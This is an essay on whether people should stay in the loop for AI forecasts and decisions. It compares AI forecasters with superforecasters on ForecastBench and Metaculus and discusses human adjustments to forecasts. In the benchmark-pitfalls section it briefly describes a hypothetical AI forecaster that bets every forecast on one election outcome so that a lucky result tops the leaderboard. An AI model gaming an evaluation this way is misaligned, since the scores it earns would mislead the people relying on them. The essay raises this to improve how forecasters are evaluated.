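# Moral Judgement, Local Context and Accountability as Reasons to Keep People in AI Forecasts and Decisions

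## The argument for keeping people in the loop, and the terms it needs

People have argued since the 1970s over which decisions a computer should never make alone, and the argument now extends to forecasting. AI forecasters are language models, usually with search tools and added instructions, that give probabilities for future events. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests them, reported that several had matched the best human forecasters. Many people still think a forecast with serious consequences should pass through a human in the loop, a person who must approve, or can change, a machine's output before it takes effect. They argue that people bring moral judgement, know the particular place or case, and can be held accountable for what happens.

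Suppose an emergency manager in a coastal county has until 6 p.m. to decide whether to evacuate a low-lying district before a hurricane. An AI forecaster estimates a 20% chance of flooding there. (An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center describes a similar future, in which computers recalculate a hurricane's intensity and time of landfall every hour and a person verifies the resulting action plans.) The 20% is a forecast, an estimate of how likely an outcome is. Ordering the evacuation is a decision, a choice of action based on both the forecast and a judgement of how good or bad the possible outcomes would be.

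The forecast alone cannot settle whether to evacuate. Suppose the manager counts the harm of evacuating as 1 and the harm of a flood with everyone at home as 10. With a 20% chance of a flood, staying put has an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 1 for leaving, so the manager orders people out. A colleague who remembers nursing-home patients dying on the road in the last evacuation might accept the same forecast but count the harm of evacuating as 3, and he would keep people at home. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) base a theory of decisions on this distinction between predicting outcomes and valuing them. They treat AI as an improvement in prediction and use "judgment" to mean determining the payoffs.

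Local knowledge can change the forecast or the consequences of acting on it. If the manager has just heard that a harbour floodgate is jammed, the 20% is too low. If she has heard that the only bridge out is closed, the 20% doesn't change, but evacuating has become more dangerous. Both facts are private information, meaning that she has them and nobody gave them to the model.

### How to score a forecast

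The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Suppose the model gives a 20% chance of flooding before each of five storms, and one of them floods the district. Each storm without a flood contributes (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 and the flood contributes (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, so the score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes a rescaled version called the Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that, on this index, always answering 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%.

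A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. One flood in five storms matches a forecast of 20%, though five storms are far too few to establish calibration. Hearing "20%" before every storm is also not very useful to the manager. A forecaster who had said 90% before the flood and 5% before each of the other storms would have scored 0.004. Distinguishing between cases in this way is called resolution, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock names calibration and resolution as the two properties that good forecasting depends on.

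Tetlock's tournaments identified the superforecasters, people whose record puts them among the most accurate few per cent. He is more critical of experts in general. At a conference in June 2026, he complained of phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%, and said that high-status forecasters have little incentive to give a number because they mostly stand to lose by it (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). This is a problem for the accountability argument for keeping people in the loop, because nobody can hold an expert to a phrase that fits whether or not the event happens.

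The Brier score also doesn't measure how much is at stake. A 20% forecast followed by a flood contributes 0.64 whether the district holds eight thousand people or an empty car park. A good score is therefore a reason to trust the model's probabilities, but not to trust it with the weights of 1, 3 and 10.

### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the case for the human in the loop runs like this:

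1. People supply moral judgement, knowledge of local context, and accountability.
2. Current AI models lack all three.
3. Predictions with serious consequences need all three.
4. So a person must stay in the loop whenever anyone acts on such a prediction.

Each premise can fail while the others hold.

People in general can plausibly supply moral judgement, local context and accountability, but the person in the loop is one individual in a specific job. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives this as a case of oversight without authority. It also describes police in Durham, who had the final say over a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending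 and frequently followed its recommendation. Their frequent agreement does not by itself show that they had stopped thinking, because officers would also often follow a good tool.

Human review sometimes clearly helps. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system that accused claimants of fraud and began to take their wages and tax refunds without anyone checking. According to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations a person had reviewed. Both the gap and the 44% error rate are large, but the gap does not measure the value of review exactly because the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest.

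The claim that models lack local context, moral judgement and accountability combines three different problems. Crootof and her co-authors, who are law professors, imagine a system that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one, and a physician who knew this would adjust the estimate. The hospital could give the model this missing fact by adding a line to a form. Whether models lack moral judgement is a harder question, and partly a matter for testing. Accountability can't be supplied by adding information, because that would not make a model something that a court or an electorate can sanction.

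Consequential predictions need to be accurate, but moral judgement is needed only in the decision, and the need varies. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) asks for formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and accepts lighter approaches where the risk is lower.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because knowing that a person is needed isn't enough to determine where in the process that person should be.

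### Approving, supervising and setting the rules

People can be involved in a system's decisions in at least three ways. A person can approve each case, as when the manager must sign every evacuation order. A person can supervise many cases, watching a system that issues alerts automatically and intervening when something looks wrong, which engineers and lawyers often call being "on the loop". Or people can set the rules in advance, deciding what the system may do and at what probability it should act, and then leave individual cases to the system. The EDPS concentrates on oversight while a system is running because it sees this as the last chance to intervene before the output takes effect. That is a good reason to have someone there if they can tell a bad output from a good one, but a weaker reason if all the useful thinking had to happen months earlier.

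Moral judgements are often best made months before an emergency. In spring, a county council can debate with residents how many needless evacuations to accept to avoid one drowning, and write the answer down as a rule, such as evacuating when the chance of flooding passes 15%. If the question is left until the evening of a flood, the answer depends on who is on shift. Some people object that only a human can see what is fair in an unusual case that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. A county that took this objection seriously would keep someone with the power to depart from the rule.

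Using local knowledge requires input from someone close to the case before the forecast is final. That person doesn't need a veto. A harbour master who can report the jammed floodgate to whoever runs the model has supplied the missing information, and this may work better than having an official nudge the 20% forecast upward by feel.

Accountability requires a named official with real authority over the outcome. Without one, there can be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody can fairly answer because a machine was involved in the decision. The official might be the person who approves each case, or the head of the agency that chose the system and set its limits, even though the agency head never sees individual cases. An approver with forty seconds per file is a poor candidate, even if the organisation chart makes them responsible.

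Crootof and colleagues count nine roles that regulators might want a person to fill, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, bearing liability, slowing the process down and keeping a job. Several of these have nothing to do with accuracy, and a regulator may want one of them even if it makes decisions less accurate. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say which role they have in mind, so nobody can tell whether the person is useful.

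### Who makes the argument, and in what form

People who defend keeping a human in the loop defend different things. Juliette Kayyem, a Harvard lecturer in international security and former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, spoke on the same panel as Tetlock in June 2026. The Harvard Kennedy School quotes her as saying, "I want predictive capability to take me up to the point of decision." Beyond that point, she wants human judgement and human responsibility before anyone deploys anything, and she compared the case with autonomous weapons. Her claim is about decisions, so it is consistent with leaving all of the forecasting to a machine.

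Her line may be hard to maintain in practice. In a second paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) show in a formal model that better prediction raises the returns to some kinds of human judgement and lowers the returns to others. They also show that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. So a county that buys a better forecaster should not expect the decision to stay with the manager just because everyone agrees that it should.

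Warren Hatch is chief executive of Good Judgment, a company that sells predictions by forecasters it has certified as "superforecasters", a term it has trademarked. He expects there to be room for people in forecasting itself where data are sparse and conditions are changing. In those conditions, he told the *New York Times*, machines are "backward looking by definition", a remark that appears in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch lists the hard cases as geopolitics, policy, emerging technology, institutional behaviour and strategic risk, and expects machines to do very well where data are plentiful and the environment is fairly stable. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review article, divides the cases in about the same way.

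"By definition" is too strong. Human forecasters also have only the past to learn from, so any difference must lie in how well each side extrapolates from a little evidence, which has to be measured. Hatch more or less concedes this when he writes that nobody has compared the two on his hard cases and that anyone who declares a winner is guessing. That applies equally to anyone who declares humans the winner. He also has a commercial interest, since his company keeps people in the loop in all its client work, according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. The stated aim of that work is the best probability estimate as fast as possible. If people stopped improving the estimate, that reason for including them would no longer hold, but Kayyem's still would.

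Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a more radical version of the argument in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They divide human judgement into seven stages, compare each with a language model's processing, and find a "fault line" at every one. At the last stage, value, they argue that a human judgement expresses what a person cares about and has consequences for that person if it is wrong, whereas a model predicts likely words and has nothing at stake. They hold that this gap remains even when the outputs are accurate and calibrated, so no benchmark result could close it, and they call for human review with clearly specified accountability in high-stakes settings.

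Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but reject the comparison between humans and models behind it. The comparison includes a person's body, history, colleagues and institutions but leaves out the model's users, its search tools and the organisation that runs it. They point out that people are often badly calibrated too, and that much of human reliability comes from written records, replication and review by others. Astronomy depends on telescopes, even though a telescope does not perceive as an astronomer does. The important questions are which operation people have delegated, and who does the checking, makes the decision and is accountable for it.

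For forecasts, the reply seems right. If floods occur about one time in five when a model gives a 20% chance, the manager can use the forecast regardless of what produced it. The fault-line argument is stronger for the weights of 1, 3 and 10. No later event will show that 3 was the wrong number, so it matters a good deal who chose it.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, set judgement against calculation in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to Just Tech's summary, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he described deciding as a computation that someone can program and choosing as the product of judgement. He took the contrast partly from Hannah Arendt, who had written that policymakers "did not judge; they calculated". *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) also quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 remark that no human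 is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", so nobody has a basis for challenging it.

*Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Weizenbaum grants that computers may reach "correct" decisions in law or psychiatry, but always on bases that no human being should accept. That objection would hold however accurate computers became. A few lines later he argues that since we do not *now* know how to make computers wise, we ought not *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This second objection would no longer apply if we learned how to make them wise, so people who cite Weizenbaum should say which objection they mean.

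### The questions in order

Anyone deciding whether to hand over a forecast or a decision, or judging whether the emergency manager chose well, can work through the question in steps, which are ordered for a practical reason. For instance, the manager cannot tell whether changing the 20% would correct an error or add one until she knows how her own forecasts compare with the model's.

1. On questions like this one, who has forecast more accurately, the model or the people actually available?
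2. Does anyone know something relevant that the model does not, and could they just tell it?
3. How much of the disagreement is about probabilities, how much about what the outcomes are worth, and who has the standing to settle the second part?
4. Who will answer for the result, and can that person change it?
5. If a person should review the output, at what point, with what information and time, and with what power to depart from it?

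## Comparing AI and human forecasters on accuracy

Accuracy comes first because it could settle early whether people need to stay involved in forecasting. If an AI's flood forecasts were clearly worse than the emergency manager's, she would keep making her own, with no need for arguments about moral judgement or accountability. If the AI's forecasts are at least as good, anyone who wants her to approve or adjust them needs a reason other than accuracy.

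Most of the public evidence comes from two organisations. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters against superforecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems compete against professional forecasters and the public.

### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from platforms where people bet on or forecast one-off events. The price on such a platform serves as a probability estimate.

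The superforecasters and the newest models have not answered any of the same questions, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds note in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts on 21 July 2024, and the newest models have answered only later questions. The institute therefore has to correct for differences in question difficulty. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) traced this correction through the published scoring code. On market questions, the institute subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. On the 57 of their market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, slightly better than the market.

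The institute converts this to a Brier Index score by adding the market's average error across all questions (0.0769 in August 2026), taking the square root, subtracting that from 1 and multiplying by 100. The superforecasters get 100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 100 × (1 − √0.25) = 50.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi, whose software searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Dominus gives its August score as 76.6. On a preliminary leaderboard that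 covers only dataset questions, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

The institute tested the assumption that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that two equally good forecasters would show a gap at least this large about 14% of the time. None of these results rules out equality by the usual 5% standard, but that doesn't prove equality, since a test with very few questions would hardly ever rule it out. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and warns that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable as time passes.

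AI matched the superforecasters sooner than most people expected. Early in 2026 Bastani and his co-authors put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points, roughly a year of AI progress, and projected parity for November. In February the institute published a survey asking when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. According to Good Judgment, the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Parity came well before any of those dates, although matching the superforecasters is easier than beating them.

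The institute promised new superforecaster forecasts in fall 2026 to replace the 2024 ones. On 19 November, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) was still citing the July result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

### The Metaculus tournaments

In its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus already compares the ten best AI systems, or bots, with fresh forecasts from ten professional forecasters ("Pros") chosen for their records on the platform. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the comparison on 99 questions in early 2026. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined each team's answers, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

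The score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), using the probability each team gave to the outcome that occurred. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts each season's average score into the probability the bots would have given the right answer on a yes-or-no question where the Pros gave it 80%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? | Bots' probability when the Pros gave 80% |
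|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 71.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No | 73.2% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 67.0% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 79.8% |

For Spring 2026, Metaculus reports a one-sided p-value of 0.247, which would be about 0.49 on a two-sided test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer. Chance could easily produce either gap between AI and the Pros. When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February, it projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027, a projection that now looks cautious.

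Individual Pros still do well. Nine of the ten ranked above every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Individual rankings depend more on luck than the team comparison does, but the drop fits the general trend.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of bot. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, about the same as the best ten in 2024. In the spring, the best ordinary model that Metaculus ran with a standard prompt came 18th among the bots, behind systems with more elaborate software for research and for combining forecasts. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. A county that buys a mid-ranked AI forecaster should not assume that it will be as accurate as human forecasters.

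On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth in the four-month tournament, which had hundreds of entrants, according to an *Economist* article in the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, reckons he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters. It also gives more points for being close to the right answer for longer, which suits a bot that can check the news all day. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, although he works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

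### Objections to the parity claim

Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's own teams discuss and revise theirs. The company also cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. The criticism is fair, but it applies much less to FutureEval, where the Pros forecast in 2026 and could argue with one another. In July, before Metaculus published the spring and summer results, Good Judgment praised it for keeping its human benchmark fresh and noted that the Pros had always won "by a large margin".

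ForecastBench also gives the humans an advantage. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark compares one AI with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. The advantage is smaller against systems like Cassi's, which combine several models.

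A second complaint is that too many of the questions suit machines. The institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like judgement, but Good Judgment notes that two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer those. Like Hatch, many respondents to the institute's survey distinguished between data-rich questions and geopolitical ones.

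De Neufville held a similar view a year ago but has changed his mind. He now thinks forecasters often use intuition because proper analysis would take too long, and that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. FutureEval's questions include elections, law and geopolitics, which also makes the bots' results hard to attribute to easy data. In the spring the bots beat the Pros on numerical questions and lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, but Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small samples.

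The objection is stronger for distant events. ForecastBench's resolved questions tend to be short-term, as Good Judgment points out, and the Cup lasts four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the *Economist* that he thinks human judgement is still better for forecasts years ahead, though good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check. A planner deciding where to build a sea wall therefore has much less evidence about which forecasts to trust than a manager preparing for a storm two days away.

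Another problem is that if developers enter enough systems, one will eventually beat the superforecasters by luck, as a survey respondent remarked. Developers can also improve their chances of a lucky win by basing many forecasts on a single outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system in 2023 that treats one side's victory in the next US presidential election as certain and bases all its political forecasts on that. It fails badly half the time, but it has a much better chance of topping a leaderboard than an honest forecaster who says 50%. In FutureEval, Metaculus guards against this by picking its ten bots on one set of questions and comparing them with the Pros on another, so lucky results in the first set don't count in the comparison. ForecastBench has no such separation, which is a reason to give FutureEval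 more weight when the two disagree, though at the moment they roughly agree.

### Copying the market

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system could do quite well by repeating that price. Good Judgment cites GPT-4.5, an older model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

Dominus calculated that someone who simply submitted those prices would score about 70.9 on the Brier Index in August 2026. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 4.7 points higher, and Cassi scored 5.7 points higher, so the best AI and the best humans seem to improve on the market price by similar amounts. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none had demonstrably beaten it after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi and the superforecasters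 did pass individual tests, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, and Dominus defends reporting these because other people had singled out both before the analysis.

The institute's results for ordinary models, which lack the top entries' tools, are less noticed but matter more to the emergency manager. The institute runs these models with and without the market price. On market questions, they scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always saying 50%. If there is no betting market on floods in her district, she needs a system that can find and weigh evidence for itself, and a high score on market questions doesn't guarantee that a system can do this. FutureEval is more reassuring because Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, but a bot with a search engine might still have found other people's forecasts of the same events.

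The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions going back to November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market's accuracy but relied heavily on market trackers and failed to depart from them when it should have, while superforecasters beat the market. The Federal Reserve normally makes only eight such decisions a year, so this is a small sample from one narrow field. Still, a system that copies the market will be wrong whenever the market is, and an official who can already see the market price learns little from its forecasts.

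### Forecasting what an action would do

Most of these questions are about what will happen. Someone making a decision often needs a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if a certain thing happens first. Evacuating a district doesn't change the 20% chance that the sea floods it, so the manager can get that figure from an ordinary forecast. But she also wants to know how likely deaths are if she orders people out and if she doesn't. A finance minister considering a tax rise is in a harder position, because almost everything she wants to know depends on what she does.

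Alexander reports that about a year before his November 2026 article, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the concept. The experts he interviewed expected gradual improvement. They would not guess whether current systems were better than an average intelligent person, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute expects results from a new benchmark within a few months. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts, though no one has yet published good evidence of their accuracy.

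A record is hard to build because, if the manager evacuates, nobody will learn whether the forecast for staying put was right. People usually score a conditional forecast only when its condition comes true, and discard the rest.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, because an action and an outcome may have a common cause. Suppose a county faces ten severe storms and ten mild ones, and evacuates before eight of the severe storms and one of the mild ones. Mild storms never kill anyone. Someone dies in 25% of severe storms with an evacuation and 50% of those without one. Two of the nine evacuations end in deaths (22%), as does one of the eleven storms without an evacuation (9%). A forecaster who reported those two figures would be perfectly calibrated, but a manager who relied on them would stop evacuating, although evacuation halves the risk of deaths in every severe storm.

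She wants a causal forecast, which compares the two actions while keeping the storm the same. In this example, asking about severe storms separately is enough, and the figures for those are 25% and 50%. Real cases have many such factors, and ten yes-or-no factors produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Alexander argues that asking people for that many forecasts would be absurd, but an AI could make them for a modest fee. This is a real advantage, but only for factors that somebody thought to include. At least one company tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

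The institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs, which they cannot do with real events. It is not yet clear how far skill at predicting a game carries over to predicting the effects of sanctions or evacuations. For now, matching human forecasters on ordinary questions is weak evidence that an AI can predict what an action will achieve.

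### Running the comparison locally

Without an AI forecaster, the manager would probably rely on whoever is on duty at 6 p.m., not on a superforecaster. The *Economist* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. An AI that matches superforecasters on a given kind of question should therefore beat most officials who have the same information. According to the article, a forecast from superforecasters can also cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the AI company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

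None of the published tests used floods in her district, so she should run her own. She can write down questions with clear answers, such as whether the water at the harbour gauge will pass two metres by midnight, and record the duty officer's forecast and the AI's before either can influence the other. She should also score a forecast that takes no skill, such as the share of past storms in which the gauge passed two metres, because it matters little whether the officer or the AI is more accurate if neither can beat it.

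The questions should be about the future, because a model may already have information about which of last year's storms caused floods. Paleka and colleagues show that limiting a search engine to older pages doesn't reliably keep later information out. If she tests conditional forecasts, she should score them separately, because good scores on ordinary questions could hide poor scores on conditional ones in a combined average.

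The number of questions needed to compare two forecasters depends on the size of the difference in their accuracy. If the differences between their squared errors on each question have a standard deviation of s and a true average of d, it takes about 7.85 × (s/d)² resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. If s is 0.15, detecting a difference of 0.05 in Brier score takes about 70 questions, and detecting a difference of 0.01 takes nearly 1,800. Questions about ten districts hit by the same storm provide much less evidence than ten unrelated questions, because the forecasts are likely to be right or wrong together.

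The same formula shows why Metaculus can't yet name a winner. Its spring results imply a standard deviation of about 18.15 points per question, so confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, and the spring comparison had 99. The 20-point gap of mid-2025 needed only about 35. At ten flood forecasts a year, the manager would need 165 years to confirm a gap the size of the spring one. She can find out within a few years whether one forecaster is much worse than the other, and if neither is, she should choose between them on other grounds.

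## Finding out whether people know something the model does not

An official can be a worse forecaster than the model and still know something useful. If an emergency manager is the only person who has heard about a jammed floodgate, her flood forecast for tonight may be more accurate than the model's, even if the model has been more accurate for the past five years. Accuracy records therefore aren't enough to decide whether to listen to her. People who want a human role in forecasting often appeal to "contextual insight" instead.

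That phrase covers several claims that need different evidence. Sometimes people mean private information, such as the news about the floodgate. Sometimes they mean tacit knowledge of how institutions behave, which comes from experience and is hard to put into words. A harbour master may be able to tell when the port authority's "fixed by tonight" means tomorrow afternoon. They may also mean recognising that an old pattern no longer holds, for instance because a new breakwater has changed how water enters the harbour and made the records of past storms misleading.

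### Meehl's broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the evidence in their head, from statistical prediction, which uses a formula or table. He found about twenty studies that compared the two, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts. Later reviews mostly agreed, although the formulas' average advantage was modest.

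Some psychologists thought the comparison missed the point. Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. He will either reoffend or not, and someone who understood all the causes in his case could say which. Nobody understands all the causes, but a clinician who understands a few more of them than the formula includes should make better predictions than the formula, and researchers can test this.

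Meehl accepted that people sometimes know something a formula does not. He imagined a formula that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who then learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to be included in it, but one would obviously keep him at home.

People think they have found a broken leg more often than they really have. In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who were free to overrule a statistical prediction found too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. A real broken leg is easy to verify and its effect is hardly in doubt. Neither is true of an impression such as "he seemed a bit low this morning", though it may feel just as compelling to the person who has it.

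### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Companies use software to forecast next month's sales of each product from past sales, and planners then adjust the forecasts for things the software has no data on, such as a coming promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of them. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy, and upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

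An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives more detail on those three companies, all of them manufacturers:

| Planners' adjustment | Smaller half: right direction | Larger half: right direction | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 55% | 74% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Downward | 63% | 79% | 46.9% | 26.6% |

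Small upward adjustments were in the right direction only slightly more than half the time. A minority of very large misses raised the average error, even though the median error on upward adjustments fell from 20.2% to 17.6%.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that large adjustments do better because planners make them only when they have good information, since senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Many small adjustments looked like tweaks to show that the planner was still doing a job. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the failures among upward adjustments to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

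They also calculate that a ban on upward adjustments would have raised the average gain from 3.6 percentage points to more than 20. The larger figure covers only the downward adjustments. Averaged over every forecast the planners changed, the gain would be about 9 points, and a ban would also have discarded the upward adjustments that were based on good information.

Planners at the fourth company, a retailer, were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand and calling the result a forecast. This helps explain why their upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. An emergency manager who raises a flood forecast from 20% to 40% "to be on the safe side" makes the same mistake. She should instead express her caution through the weight she gives each outcome.

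The software in these companies was also crude. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate on average than the software's forecasts, so some adjustments may have corrected for a poor formula without adding knowledge of the market. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a larger analysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products.

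### Where an AI forecaster went wrong

The planners were correcting formulas that used little except past sales. An AI forecaster can read about the promotion, so a person should have less to add. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) examined what such a system still gets wrong. They all work at FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters.

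Bench to the Future 2 is a forecasting test with 1,417 questions, written in October 2025 about events in the rest of that year. Many are on policy, courts, economics and diplomacy. FutureSearch saved about 10,000 web pages for each question, so models whose training data ended before October 2025 can research the questions in this archive long after the events without seeing the answers. Anyone can rerun the test, and reviewers can read every search the system made.

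The best of the four ordinary AI agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had a Brier score of 0.131. FutureSearch also built a stronger system, using methods such as averaging repeated runs and supplying forecasts on related questions. On the same 1,367 questions, this system scored 0.119 and the Opus agent scored 0.130.

Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts, made up of roughly the worst 5% by score and roughly the 5% that fell furthest behind the stronger system. Comparing the agent with the stronger system guarded against hindsight. A forecast of 20% looks bad whenever the event happens, but if another system gave 60% without knowing the outcome, a better forecast was probably available. FutureSearch also ran the agent again and kept only the errors it made both times.

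The experts thought most of the 130 low-scoring forecasts were good, but they found serious strategic errors in 24. Some were errors of technique. The agent sometimes showed that an extreme version of an outcome was unlikely and then lowered its probability for a milder version too, kept relying on a historical frequency after something had disrupted the process that produced it, or replaced a very good forecast with a more conservative one. In other cases, it misjudged which political and business leaders would do what they had announced, or misunderstood what those leaders most wanted.

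One question was whether the union of Nigerian university lecturers, ASUU, would begin a new nationwide strike lasting at least seven days between 15 October and the end of December. A two-week warning strike had started on 13 October, too early to count. The Opus agent put the probability at 72% on its first run and 75% on its second. It relied heavily on the union president's statement that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". At the same press conference, he said the union would meet after the warning strike to decide when to begin an indefinite one. The agent noted this during its research but left it out of its final reasoning.

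The stronger system gave 30%. It considered that talks had made progress on five of the union's seven demands, that ASUU usually gives the government several weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike, and that universities close for Christmas. ASUU suspended the strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December, so the answer was no. A single outcome can't prove that 30% was right, but the reasons behind it were better.

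Another question was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a recycling and waste bill (the "circular economy" bill) by the end of the year. The house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on the bill but never held it. The Opus agent gave a 30% chance of approval. It had missed that Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit, COP30, which gave the government a reason to want the bill passed soon. None of its 17 searches mentioned the summit. On the second run it found the connection, but only went up to 35%. The stronger system gave 70%, and the house approved the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

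The system that did better was also software, and any knowledge it had of union bargaining and summit diplomacy came from its training and from web pages, although these look like things that someone with long experience in Abuja or Brasília would have known. The study had no human forecasts of these questions to compare, so it can't show that people would have avoided these errors. The reviewers recognised them with the outcomes available, which is easier than forecasting.

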